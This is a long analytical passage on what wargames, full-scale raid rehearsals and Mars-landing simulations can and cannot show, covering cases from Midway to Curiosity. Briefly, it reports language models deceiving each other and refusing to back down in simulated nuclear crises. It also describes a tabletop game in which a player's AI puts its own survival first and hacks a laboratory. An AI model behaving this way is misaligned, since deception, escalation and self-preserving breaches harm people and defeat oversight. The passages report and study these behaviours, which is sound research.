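Suppose a navy uses a wargame to test a plan to relieve a besieged island. The game's designers write a scenario that sets out where the forces are, what each side wants and how the fighting began. A Blue team plays the navy's side and a Red team plays the enemy. The teams sit in separate rooms, and each gets only the information its scouts could have collected. Each team writes orders for the next two days. Umpires combine the orders, work out who found whom and who was hit, and tell each team what it would know. The teams then write new orders. Someone records the orders and rulings, and afterwards analysts trace the important results back to the decisions that caused them.

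In a *rigidly assessed* wargame, umpires follow written rules, and tables or dice settle each battle. In a *freely assessed* game, umpires use their judgement, and they may work backwards from a situation the sponsor wants the players to face. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, sees a use for both, but he thinks analysts can learn something from who won only if the game was rigidly assessed and its rules represent combat well.

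Luck can make a wargame's result misleading. In one board game at Newport, a small Red force could score a hit only by rolling a 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die. It did so about five times in a row and badly damaged a larger Blue fleet. The chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000. Running the game thousands of times would show how rare this result was, but organizations run most wargames only once.

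Players also take risks that real commanders would avoid, because nobody dies and they don't need to save any ships for later. In Cold War games, Blue players often left ships full of marines in exposed positions and lost them. The people who run a game can distort it too. In a large game at Newport in 2000, a few experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. Blue struck first and won easily, and the official report attributed the win to Blue's computer networks. Rubel, who was there, thought the leadership cell was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

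### What specialists claim for games

*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) argues mainly that wargames are useful for training. Perla and McGrady claim that playing a game is more like living through an event than reading about one, so it prepares people to make decisions under stress even if the real crisis differs in its details. Their evidence is thin and comes partly from experiments on how people read stories, one of which, they admit, "doesn't prove much". Their historical cases are mixed. They credit games of the 1920s and 1930s with training the commanders who won the war in the Pacific, but a game that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

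A vivid game can also persuade people of something false. In 1998 President Clinton read an alarming novel about a biological attack, and the White House ran a wargame on the same subject. He then asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. The threat may have justified the money, but a well-written novel and an exciting game could have had the same effect even if it hadn't.

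The case for games is stronger when players are looking for weak assumptions in a plan. Rubel describes a game in which a state emergency agency discovered that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster rather than expect it to arrive. In another, planners learned that none of the armed services had bought enough equipment to suppress enemy air defences for an early airborne assault. Players can confirm such gaps by reading the law or counting the equipment, so they don't have to rely on the game.

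Comparing two plans requires more trust in the rules. If the rules make every submarine too hard to find, they will favour the plan with more submarines. Forecasting requires even more trust, because the forecaster also has to know how likely the real leaders are to choose as the players did. Rubel rejects using games to forecast. He calls the knowledge from a game "indicative", meaning it can suggest what might happen and which causes might matter, but someone still has to judge whether they apply. China Focus' *Wargaming Taiwan* gives the same warning about more recent games.

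### Newport and Midway

The best-known evidence that wargames can predict real events comes from Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. He later wrote that officers at Newport had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised him except the kamikaze attacks near the end.

Nimitz's recollection is good evidence that the games had prepared him, but players who try enough versions of a war will cover most of what happens, along with a great deal that doesn't. He could not have used the games before the war to tell which version would come true. He was also looking back after a victory, when it is easier to remember the games that matched what happened. The games did not include kamikaze attacks.

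The games also repeatedly suggested that a fleet sent to relieve the Philippines would first need bases in the Marianas, the Carolines or the Marshalls, which lie between Hawaii and the Philippines. This result depended mostly on distance and supply, which rules can represent fairly well. Yet according to Rubel, officers who wanted to sail straight across the Pacific remained more influential until the mid-1930s, so the navy took years to fully accept it.

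Japanese officers also wargamed their plan for Midway before the battle in June 1942. In the familiar account, which appears in the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), several Japanese carriers sank in the game, and the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors. Japan then lost four carriers in the real battle.

Rubel, citing a book by the Japanese naval airman Mitsuo Fuchida, gives a different account, in which the umpires restored one carrier and were right to. The dice had given a hit to bombers flying level, which rarely hit ships, so the loss was a freak result like the one in the board game. The battle supports this view, since level bombers from Midway hit none of the carriers and dive-bombers from American carriers destroyed all four. The loss in the game was therefore a weak prediction, because it had the wrong cause.

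The real warning came during the game, when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question. Their plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write another, but they didn't even add search flights in the direction an ambush would come from. Historians have found serious errors in Fuchida's account of the battle, so his account of the game also deserves some caution.

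### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military's Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge for about three weeks in July and August 2002 to test new ideas for winning quickly with better information. It involved 13,500 people and 42 linked simulation programs. It was also partly a live exercise with real troops, ships and aircraft, and this caused much of the trouble.

In a wargame set in 2007, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played a rogue commander in a Gulf country. His declassified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes how he fought Blue, the American side. He expected Blue to intercept radio and telephone calls, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. Blue issued an ultimatum that would expire on 27 July, and he tried twice to open talks but failed.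 On 26 July he rehearsed an attack with about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. The next day, after more American amphibious ships had entered the Gulf, he struck first with aircraft, ships and missiles.

A retired naval officer reviewed the simulated hits and judged that Blue's losses included several major warships and four amphibious ships. The exercise's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they based that number on what Blue needed to continue.

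The commander who sank the American fleet in the Millennium Challenge wargame may have owed much of his success to faults in the simulation, although the familiar story credits his cleverness and says the generals rigged the rest of the game. At a Pentagon briefing, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), William Kernan, the general in charge, agreed that the enemy team had sunk the fleet. But he said the real ships had to stay in permitted training lanes, and the software had moved the simulated ships to match. This put them just off the enemy's coast, when they would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The simulated ships' defences had also begun firing at civilian traffic, so the staff had switched some of the defences off.

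Van Riper concedes another fault, which kept some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, Blue's losses fell by only one ship. But the officer did not also move the fleet back over the horizon, so the two accounts do not show how many ships would have survived.

Some errors favoured Blue instead. By Van Riper's count, Blue's ships fired 67 more ballistic missile interceptors than the navy could have owned by then, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

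Restoring the ships was reasonable in itself. Zenko (2015) calls the exercise "corrupted" in *Millennium Challenge*, but in an interview with The Spokesman-Review he defended this step because the organizers had a large, complicated programme to complete. The large transport aircraft, for example, were available for only 36 hours. Analysts could still have learned from the first result if they had kept it separate from what followed.

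The later scripting damaged the exercise more. On 29 July the exercise's director began giving instructions directly to Red's staff. The controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. They refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough force to attack four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location every day until Blue killed him on the 9th.

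From 29 July the game was in effect freely assessed, and its results could not show whether Blue's ideas would defeat an enemy who was trying to win. Kernan denied that he had decided the outcome in advance and said he was testing how quickly commanders could share information and plan an operation. A scripted enemy does less harm to that kind of test. He also put forward only two of the four main concepts for approval, which is evidence that the exercise was not entirely a show. Still, his command had promised an enemy who could win, and it took that enemy away after less than a week. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, co-written by a member of the Red team, uses the exercise as an example of how not to run a wargame.

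### Two dozen invasions of Taiwan

Repeating a wargame is one way to guard against a freak result. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023) describes how the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The players included retired officers, government officials and think-tank experts, who moved forces on maps while umpires kept order, according to Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022).

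The designers kept the same rules throughout. They ran their base scenario three times and changed the assumptions in other runs. For example, Japan fought from the start in some of these runs, and Taiwan fought alone in one. The invasion failed in most scenarios, though Cancian reports that American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of people, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships.

How often the invasion fails across the 24 games depends partly on which scenarios the designers chose, so "most of 24" is not the probability that a real invasion would fail. Suppose the invasion fails in 90 per cent of games if Japan helps and 30 per cent if it doesn't. Designers who run 20 games with Japan's help and 4 without should expect about 19 failures, or 80 per cent. If they run 4 with Japan's help and 20 without, they should expect about 10 failures, or 40 per cent, under the same rules.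 To get a real probability, they would need to know how likely Japan is to help, which they couldn't learn by playing more games.

Repeating a single scenario would avoid this problem, but even if three runs all ended the same way, the true rate of the opposite result could be as high as 63 per cent, by the formula for clean records given earlier. That rate would also apply only to the game. If the rules let too many missiles hit their targets, all 24 runs share the error.

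The runs are more useful for comparison. If designers change one assumption and the invasion starts to succeed, that assumption deserves attention, whatever its probability. Counting results across unrelated games is much riskier. Rubel imagines two games in which the same class of ship keeps sinking. In one, the ships are vulnerable, but in the other, the umpires sink them to see how officers handle the reports.

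Politics is difficult to include in a wargame. Lawfare argues that designers can hardly study political and military questions rigorously in the same game, because the two require different kinds of information. Designers usually assume an answer to whether the American public would support a war, which an invader cannot deduce. They also usually assume that China chooses to invade. CSIS later ran 26 games about a blockade instead of an invasion and presented them in *Lights Out*.

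### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to test language models as wargame players because the models can play thousands of games without the room full of experts that CSIS needed for every session.

The most direct comparison of language models with people is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and so did language models. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive. Their choices also varied by model and by whether the model decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. The imaginary players hardly disagreed in these discussions. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, though such differences would surely matter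 in a team of real people.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also behave oddly. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. They tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. None of them chose to give way, even under severe pressure, and the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not hold them back. Real leaders sometimes give way, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne thinks such games can be valuable, but only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

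More repetition can't replace that calibration. Suppose the simulated players differ from real leaders by an average of b, and results vary between games with a standard deviation of s. The expected squared error of the average over n independent games is

b² + s²/n.

Running more simulated games reduces the random error in an estimate, but not the bias. For example, real leaders might back down in 40 per cent of crises of a certain kind, and simulated leaders in only 10 per cent. After 24 games, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. After 10,000 games, the standard error is 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 30 points too low, so the researchers would be more confident in a wrong answer.

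Using several models would help if their mistakes differed, but the models learned from much of the same text and may share many of them. In the digital twin study described earlier, simulated people also varied less than real people, so a thousand simulated generals may produce far fewer than a thousand distinct opinions.

Running a simulated wargame many times makes freak dice rolls easy to recognize and lets designers try hundreds of combinations of assumptions instead of two dozen. It can also expose weak assumptions in a plan. If a plan fails in 3 runs out of 10,000 because both of its supply routes cross the same bridge, a planner can confirm the problem on a map, even if the simulated general who blew up the bridge was unrealistic. But a planner who searches for the plan that wins most often may find one that works only because the simulated enemy never retreats.

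To test whether models can stand in for human players, researchers could have people and models play the same new scenarios, and record the models' choices before anyone sees what the people did. Even a close match would show only that the models resemble people playing a game. Players take risks that real commanders wouldn't, and a model that imitated the players perfectly would take the same risks.

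### Playing a more capable opponent

Experts can at least play a general or a president from some knowledge of how such people think. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a game in which he had to play an AI opponent more capable than himself. The game was based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems help build better AI systems and become superhuman by the end of 2027. About a dozen people took part, and the others played characters such as the US president, his chief of staff and the AI safety community.

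Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which Adler's AI character became more capable. A dice roll decided its values, because the designers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. A bad roll gave Adler an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. He admits that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence.

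If a human player like Adler finds a plan that defeats the other players, and the plan really is feasible, a more capable AI could probably find it too. His failure to find one, though, would be only weak evidence that none exists. For example, strong Go players used KataGo for years without noticing a weakness that a program trained to beat it eventually found.

A facilitator can try to make up the difference, perhaps by ruling that the AI has broken into a laboratory's computers even though Adler can't explain how. This gives the other players useful practice against a stronger opponent. But the ruling assumes that an AI could do this, so the game isn't evidence that it could.

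The exercise is better suited to testing the human players. If the president orders a laboratory to shut down its AI and nobody at the table knows who has the authority to do it, the players have learned something useful, even if Adler played the AI badly. The share of such games that end in peace would not show the real chance of a peaceful outcome, because the designers chose the odds that the AI would start with dangerous values.

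## Rehearsing raids on full-scale replicas

Special forces often rehearse a raid by building a full-scale copy of the target and attacking it with the people, aircraft and equipment they will use in the real raid. This lets them practise tasks such as landing a helicopter in a courtyard, which a wargame player only has to order.

### What a replica can test

The US Army distinguishes three kinds of rehearsal. In a backbrief, junior leaders explain the plan back to their commander. In a reduced-force rehearsal, the leaders walk through the plan without most of their troops. In a full-force rehearsal, everyone practices it. A full-force rehearsal takes the most time and is the hardest to hide, but it tests things that a discussion or a computer model can easily leave out.

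If the designers of a computer model assume that twelve soldiers can leave a helicopter in 20 seconds, the simulated soldiers always will. A full-force rehearsal can reveal delays that nobody thought to model, such as a rifle sling catching on the door. The soldiers also find out whether they can move quickly in the dark, hear an order over the engines and recognise who gives it. A commander can remove a team without warning to see whether the others take over its job.

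These advantages come from using real people and equipment, but the surroundings are still a copy and colleagues play the enemy. The movers from earlier sections could build a plywood copy of the stairwell and carry the real sofa up it. They would soon discover the sofa's weight, which their drawing left out, but they wouldn't learn that the real stairs are slippery.

### McRaven's theory

*The Theory of Special Operations* (McRaven, 1993) tries to explain why a small force can defeat a larger one defending a fortified position. William McRaven was then a US Navy SEAL officer and later commanded the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

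Defenders usually have the advantage, so attackers try to bring superior numbers. Yet in 1940, 69 German commandos defeated 650 soldiers at Eben Emael in Belgium, the largest fortress of its time. They landed by glider and gained a decisive advantage within five minutes, although the Belgians fought on for another day. In *Spec Ops*, the book that grew out of his thesis, McRaven calls this advantage *relative superiority*. Attackers are often in the most danger just before they achieve it, so they need to achieve it quickly. They then have to keep it until they finish the job, which may include getting away.

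McRaven identifies six principles behind success: simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose. Repetition supports several of the others, because practice makes each step faster and a full rehearsal exposes parts of the plan that are too complicated or don't fit together.

His evidence comes from eight raids, and according to Sandboxx's *Spec Ops*, he set out to study successful ones. This makes it hard to tell how much repetition contributed. By Bayes' rule, learning that a force rehearsed thoroughly multiplies the odds that its raid succeeded by

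P(rehearsed | success) / P(rehearsed | failure).

To judge whether rehearsal predicts success, we need to know how often failed forces rehearsed as well as how often successful ones did. Suppose 90 per cent of successful forces rehearsed thoroughly. If 45 per cent of failed forces did too, learning that a force rehearsed thoroughly should double our estimate of its odds of success. If 90 per cent of failed forces did, it should leave our estimate unchanged.

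McRaven acknowledges that all eight forces had almost unlimited resources and the best intelligence their countries could provide, which might explain much of their success. As he told the Academy of Achievement, he also relied partly on interviews with men in their seventies and eighties. They were often recalling events from half a century earlier. Weak evidence is common in this field. In *Why Special Operations?*, Schroden (2020) jokes that papers proposing a new theory of special operations follow a standard template, which can include testing the theory on cases "hand-picked" to flatter it.

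McRaven considered the American raid on Son Tay, one of his eight cases, the best modern example of a successful special operation, even though it freed no prisoners. His theory concerns whether a small force can take its target, which it can do without achieving the purpose of the raid.

### Son Tay, 1970

Son Tay was a prison camp 23 miles west of Hanoi, where American analysts believed North Vietnam was holding dozens of American prisoners. The rescue force included 56 Special Forces soldiers, supported by more than 100 aircraft, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rescue Attempt*.

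The raiders practised at an air base in Florida. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* describes a tabletop model of the camp, code-named Barbara, which they could view from any angle and under the light of different phases of the moon. They also had a full-scale mock-up. The aircrews practised flying different types of aircraft close together at night, at low level and without using their radios, and landing a helicopter inside the compound's walls. The men trained without knowing the target, as SOFREP notes, so a full rehearsal did not have to reveal it to everyone involved.

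On the night of 20 November, the helicopter carrying the ground commander, Arthur Simons, landed by mistake at another compound nearby. The other teams switched to a plan they had practised in case they lost that helicopter, and Simons's group rejoined them within minutes. No American was killed, but the raiders found the cells empty.

According to Barnett (2015), the North Vietnamese moved the prisoners in mid-July, just as the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the concept. All the training in Florida therefore took place after the prisoners had left. Some of the facts a rehearsal depends on can change while it is under way. Another month of practice would have made the raiders faster at searching the camp, but it would not have revealed that the camp was empty.

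### Entebbe, 1976

The Israeli commandos who flew to Entebbe, in Uganda, had only days to prepare. Hijackers were holding about 100 hostages, most of them Israelis, in an old airport terminal some 4,000 kilometres from Israel.

The planners had unusually good information about the building. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Israeli firm had built it and still had the blueprints, and an agent in a light aircraft faked an emergency so he could circle the airport and photograph it. The Jerusalem Post's *Back to Entebbe* recounts that Israeli agents also questioned released hostages, who described the terminal and the hijackers' behaviour.

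On Thursday afternoon, 90 minutes before the hijackers' deadline, Israel still had no firm plan and announced that it would negotiate. The hijackers extended the deadline to Sunday, which gave the commandos time to practise on a rough mock-up and run through the whole assault on Friday night, before they left on Saturday. The offer may not have been just a trick to gain time. *Israel declassifies Entebbe raid documents on eve of 50th anniversary* (Rommen, 2026) reports that documents declassified in 2026 show officials privately considered negotiating.

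The assault team drove towards the terminal in a black Mercedes, hoping that Ugandan soldiers would mistake it for their president's car. Two sentries challenged it anyway. The commandos opened fire and lost some of the element of surprise before they reached the building, but they ran the rest of the way and killed the hijackers before most of the hostages were harmed. Three hostages and the assault team's commander, Yonatan Netanyahu, died, and Ugandans later murdered a fourth hostage, who was in hospital.

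The rehearsal's exact contribution is hard to determine. Netanyahu's brother Iddo told the Hudson Institute that the army's records of the assault were "erroneous and slipshod". He isn't neutral, but participants have disagreed about the details for decades. He also pointed out that if gunfire had disabled the transport planes, Israel would have had no way to rescue the raiding force.

### Eagle Claw, 1980

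McRaven's eight cases don't include one like Eagle Claw, the American attempt to rescue hostages from the embassy in Tehran. The main source on Eagle Claw is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), written by six senior officers led by James Holloway, a retired admiral. One of the six, LeRoy Manor, had commanded the Son Tay operation.

Eight helicopters were to fly almost 600 nautical miles at night from an aircraft carrier to a strip of Iranian desert called Desert One. Transport planes would meet them there with fuel and the assault force. The mission could continue from there only if at least six helicopters were still working.

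The crews practised for over five months, partly in the deserts of the western United States. Their first combined exercise went badly, and the commander replaced nine pilots. Later exercises went better, but the whole force never rehearsed the final plan together. The closest it came to rehearsing Desert One was an exercise with two transport planes and four helicopters, less than two weeks before the mission. The commanders decided against a full rehearsal mainly to keep the mission secret.

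On the night of 24 April, one crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of possible rotor blade failure. The rest flew into clouds of dust, where another helicopter lost some of its instruments and turned back. A third arrived with a hydraulic fault that nobody could repair in time. With only five working helicopters left, the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane, and eight men died.

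A full rehearsal would probably have exposed some of the problems at Desert One. People struggled to hear one another over twenty-eight running engines, and some pilots didn't recognise the men giving them orders. But Holloway's group concluded that fixing these problems would not have changed the outcome. In comments published by the Office of the Historian, a reviewer linked the problems to the lack of a full rehearsal and thought the group had understated them.

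A rehearsal in America would not have revealed the dust either, unless the same kind of cloud had happened to appear there. The planners already had a table showing how often suspended dust occurred in each part of Iran, but it never reached the pilots because the commanders had kept the weather forecasters away from them for secrecy. The second helicopter turned back about 25 minutes before it would have reached clear air. Its pilot later said he would probably have gone on if he had known this. The crew of the leading transport plane knew, but the plan called for radio silence.

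The rotor blade warning had come up in training. Anyone who had followed it up would have found that blades of this type had flown for 38,216 hours without a crack. Of 210 blades that the navy had sent back for inspection or repair, 43 had triggered the warning, and all were sound. The manufacturer had calculated that a cracked blade would last another 27 hours at 120 knots. The rehearsals had revealed one of the faults that ended the mission, but nobody had worked out what a pilot should do about it.

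### Abbottabad, 2011

Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the SEALs practised for a few weeks on full-scale mock-ups. One was in the Nevada desert, at a similar elevation to the real house. According to Nellis Air Force Base, workers built the sites in a hurry and surrounded them with chain-link fence instead of thick walls. The Christian Science Monitor's *'No Easy Day'* reports that the SEALs demonstrated the plan to McRaven and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff about two weeks before the raid.

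A helicopter stays up by pushing air down. The solid walls at the real house deflected this air back up into the rotor, and the first helicopter lost lift as it hovered over the courtyard. The mock-up had a fence instead, which let the air escape. According to Forces News' *Navy SEALs surprise bin Laden's son Khalid*, this is why the rehearsals didn't reveal the problem.

The planners knew about the walls. Analysts had built a miniature of the compound at a scale of one inch to seven feet, and Fox News reported that it included every wall, tree and rubbish bin. But it was too small for test flights, so the planners couldn't use it to test how the walls would affect the air around a helicopter. They could have tested this at the full-scale mock-up if it had had the right walls.

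The pilot brought the helicopter down, and no one aboard was seriously hurt. The SEALs continued on foot, while the second crew landed outside the walls instead of hovering over the house as planned. After the raid, the SEALs blew up the damaged helicopter, and a larger one that had been waiting nearby picked up the stranded men.

*The Abbottabad raid and the theory of special operations* (Wirtz, 2021) traces the influence of McRaven's thesis on the raid. The raid's success is some evidence for the theory, but it is only one case, and the theory's author planned the raid with enormous resources.

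### Caracas, 2026

American forces also appear to have used a replica before they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. President Trump said they had built a house identical to Maduro's (Axios, *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded*, 2026). Reuters' sources also described an exact replica (Reuters, carried by Dawn, *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces*, 2026). Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the forces had rehearsed repeatedly for months and were ready by early December (Fortune, 2026).

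The operation used more than 150 aircraft and took under three hours, according to Luberisse (2026). No American died, though Trump said a few were wounded. These accounts are good evidence that the rehearsals took place, but they come from officials and their colleagues in the days after the operation succeeded. They don't describe how the replica differed from the house, so they can't show how much its accuracy mattered.

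### Where the copies differed

The table sorts the differences in the four older raids by the sources of failure described earlier.

| Raid | Difference from the rehearsal | Source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Son Tay | No prisoners in the camp | Wrong parameter |
| Son Tay | Another compound nearby | Missing cause |
| Entebbe | Sentries challenged the car | People who react |
| Eagle Claw | More breakdowns than expected | Wrong parameter |
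| Eagle Claw | Suspended dust | Missing cause |
| Abbottabad | Solid walls deflected the air | Missing cause |

The empty camp belongs with the wrong parameters because the plan included a number of prisoners, and that number was wrong. The North Vietnamese can't have emptied the camp in reaction to the rehearsals, which had not yet begun. The dust and the walls are harder to classify because people on each staff knew about them, but the rehearsals omitted them and the pilots learned their effects only in the air.

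Most of the differences were in the surroundings or the enemy, which a physical rehearsal can only copy. The exception was the helicopter breakdowns, since the crews had practised with real helicopters. But they needed many flights to estimate how often several would fail on the same night.

None of these cases clearly involves model exploitation, probably because the planners compared a few plans instead of searching through thousands. The choice of how many helicopters to send on Eagle Claw comes closest. The planners wanted a small force, and a statistical analysis seemed to show that eight helicopters were enough. If such an analysis is slightly optimistic, planners who choose the smallest force that passes it will tend to choose one that is too small.

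### Spare capacity and practised improvisation

The Abbottabad raid could continue after the loss of a helicopter because another was available. A spare helicopter helps whatever caused the loss, while a more accurate replica helps a team prepare only for the causes it reproduces.

Suppose each of Eagle Claw's helicopters had an 80 per cent chance of reaching Desert One in working order, independently of the others. The chance of having at least six would then be:

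| Helicopters launched | Chance of at least six |
|---|---|
| 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 11 | 99% |

Holloway's group thought planners free of other constraints would have wanted at least ten helicopters, and found the carrier could have launched eleven. But the real failures were not independent, because every crew flew into the same dust. The dust also made the helicopters up to 85 minutes late, when the plan allowed only an hour for delays, so the force might have run out of darkness even with six working helicopters. The force that captured Maduro had more time to spare and waited several days for high winds and heavy cloud to clear, according to The Washington Times (2026).

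Spare helicopters would have made Eagle Claw easier to detect, and its planners kept the force small partly for that reason. Secrecy also ruled out the full rehearsal, an independent review of the plan and most use of the radio. Holloway's group believed that the commanders could have safely relaxed some of these rules, but admitted that nobody could say how far. The rules did keep the Iranians from discovering the plan beforehand.

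Spares also help only if people know how to use them. The Son Tay raiders had practised what to do without one of their helicopters. Eagle Claw's crews had practised flying in radio silence, and once the dust separated them, each pilot had to decide what to do without knowing how many others were still on their way.

Spare capacity could not have made the Son Tay rescue succeed, because the cells held no prisoners. To learn this beforehand, the raiders would have needed a recent observation of the camp, and a probe to get one might have warned the guards.

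### What the crews had already done

The forces in the successful raids had learned a great deal from earlier operations. The Israeli unit that led the assault at Entebbe had stormed a hijacked airliner four years before. The SEAL team sent to Abbottabad had helped rescue a merchant captain from Somali pirates in 2009, as Popular Science's *Before the Raid, SEALs Rehearsed in a Full-Scale Replica* notes, and had spent much of the previous decade at war. Special Forces Association Chapter 78's *The Real Son Tay Raid* argues that links to a secret American unit that had operated behind enemy lines during the Vietnam War were perhaps the most important factor at Son Tay. The claim is plausible, though a veterans' association may be biased towards it.

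Eagle Claw's helicopter crews had less relevant experience. The commanders had started with a minesweeping squadron, because it flew the right type of helicopter, and paired its pilots with Marines who knew assault missions. The US Air Force had 96 pilots with current practice in long-range flight and aerial refuelling on similar helicopters. Holloway's group thought it easier to learn a slightly different helicopter than a completely different kind of mission, but found no evidence that other crews would have done better on the night.

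The raids are too few to separate the effect of experience from that of rehearsal, resources or luck. But the earlier operations were real-world trials, even though none took place at the final target. In the successful raids, the replica mainly helped people who could already fly, shoot and improvise under fire apply those skills to a particular building. A team without that experience would need the rehearsal to teach it much more, including how its members behave when someone is shooting at them.

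## Landing on another world at the first attempt

Unlike a team of raiders, a spacecraft landing on Mars faces no enemy that will react to it, and physicists know the laws that govern its fall. But engineers can't rehearse the whole landing, even on a replica, because nowhere on Earth combines Mars's weak gravity with its thin air. When NASA's Curiosity rover landed in August 2012, it was the first time the complete sequence had been run. Engineers couldn't help during the landing, because it took seven minutes and radio signals took about 14 minutes to travel between the planets.

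### How engineers test a landing

Engineers begin with a simulator that combines models of the atmosphere, the vehicle and its sensors with the lander's own flight software. Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* describes the simulator for Curiosity, which tracked 14 separate objects, including the rover, the parachute and the parts that the spacecraft dropped on the way down.

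The engineers then simulate thousands of landings using the *Monte Carlo* method. Each run draws random values for whatever they are unsure of, such as the exact speed of arrival or the density of the air. Curiosity's simulator varied 682 such quantities and recorded 4,834 results per run, which the team condensed into a scorecard of about 700 statistics. For example, if braking had exceeded the spacecraft's limit of 15 times Earth's gravity in 8 of 8,000 runs, the estimated chance of breaking that limit would have been 0.1 per cent. The team could then have changed the design or the landing site and run everything again. This resembles domain randomization, except that the runs test a finished design instead of training a policy.

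The ranges for these random values come mostly from tests of separate parts. Curiosity's engineers opened its parachute in a wind tunnel and flew its landing radar over the desert on aircraft. Drop tests show whether a lander's legs survive the impact. In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately feed the software a false reading or make a part fail, then watch how the rest of the system responds. Outside experts also review the plan and may draw a *fault tree*, which starts from a disaster, such as the engines stopping too early, and works back to its possible causes.

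### Curiosity's predicted and actual landing

Curiosity weighed about 900 kilograms, five times as much as either of the rovers before it. It was the first spacecraft to steer itself through the Martian atmosphere. After the parachute slowed the spacecraft, a rocket-powered stage lowered the rover to the ground on cables, using a system called the *sky crane* that nobody had flown before.

Way compared the flight with 8,001 simulated landings. The table gives each result's distance from the simulated average in standard deviations. Way counts anything within about 1.5 as good agreement and anything beyond 3 as a significant disagreement.

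| Measurement | Actual value | Standard deviations from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 2.4 km | 0.7 |
| Strongest braking in the atmosphere | 12.6 g | −0.5 |
| Strongest braking under the parachute | 6.1 g | −0.8 |
| Fastest rotation under the parachute | 69° per second | 1.0 |
| Wait before range steering began | 45.9 s | −3.8 |
| Final manoeuvre before the parachute opened | 19.3 s | 3.2 |
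| Last stage of the descent | 9.7 s | 2.6 |

The simulator predicted the landing place well. It put 99 per cent of landings inside an ellipse of about 19 by 6 kilometres, and fewer than a quarter of the simulated landings came closer to the target than the real one. It was less accurate about the parachute. According to *Reconstruction of the Mars Science Laboratory Parachute Performance*, the typical simulated opening force was 14 per cent higher than the real one. Overestimating the force is the safer error when checking whether a parachute will tear.

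The last three rows show where the simulator was wrong. High in the atmosphere, drag was about 20 per cent stronger than expected, so the spacecraft slowed enough to begin steering towards its target sooner than in any simulated landing. The steering then corrected for the difference. Later, at supersonic speed, the spacecraft slowed less than expected and opened its parachute about two seconds late and 340 metres too low. This did no harm because the landing site's low elevation left plenty of height to spare.

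The third error could have been more serious. During the final descent, the spacecraft ignored four of its six radar beams in case they locked on to the rover hanging below. With only two beams left, the software had to work out its vertical speed partly from an assumed value for gravity. Gravity at the site was weaker than assumed, by less than 0.05 per cent of Earth's gravity, so the rover came down at about 0.65 metres per second instead of 0.75. An equal error in the other direction would have brought its speed to the limit of 0.85 or beyond and put a heavy load on its wheels and suspension. The simulator had used a simplified model of Martian gravity although a more detailed one was available, and the team had not fully appreciated how much this mattered.

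Curiosity is still strong evidence for rehearsal, because the sky crane worked the first time anyone used it on another planet. But much of the rest of the landing system had flown before, with heatshield and parachute technology that went back to the Viking landers of 1976. The simulation program's accuracy in 2012 also came partly from real landings. NASA had used the program for three earlier Mars projects, and engineers had developed its equations for connected objects, such as a capsule hanging from a parachute, for the rovers that landed in 2004. Way's comparison was meant to improve the program for the next mission.

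### The signal that Mars Polar Lander should have ignored

Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, when it turned to enter the atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concludes that the engines probably shut down too early. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a magnetic sensor in each leg was supposed to detect the ground and trigger the shutdown. The sensors could also give a false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. The software should have discarded that signal, but it probably kept it and cut the engines as soon as it began checking for touchdown, at a height of 40 metres. Even starting from rest, a lander falling from that height on Mars would hit the ground at about 17 metres per second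 (√(2 × 3.7 × 40)).

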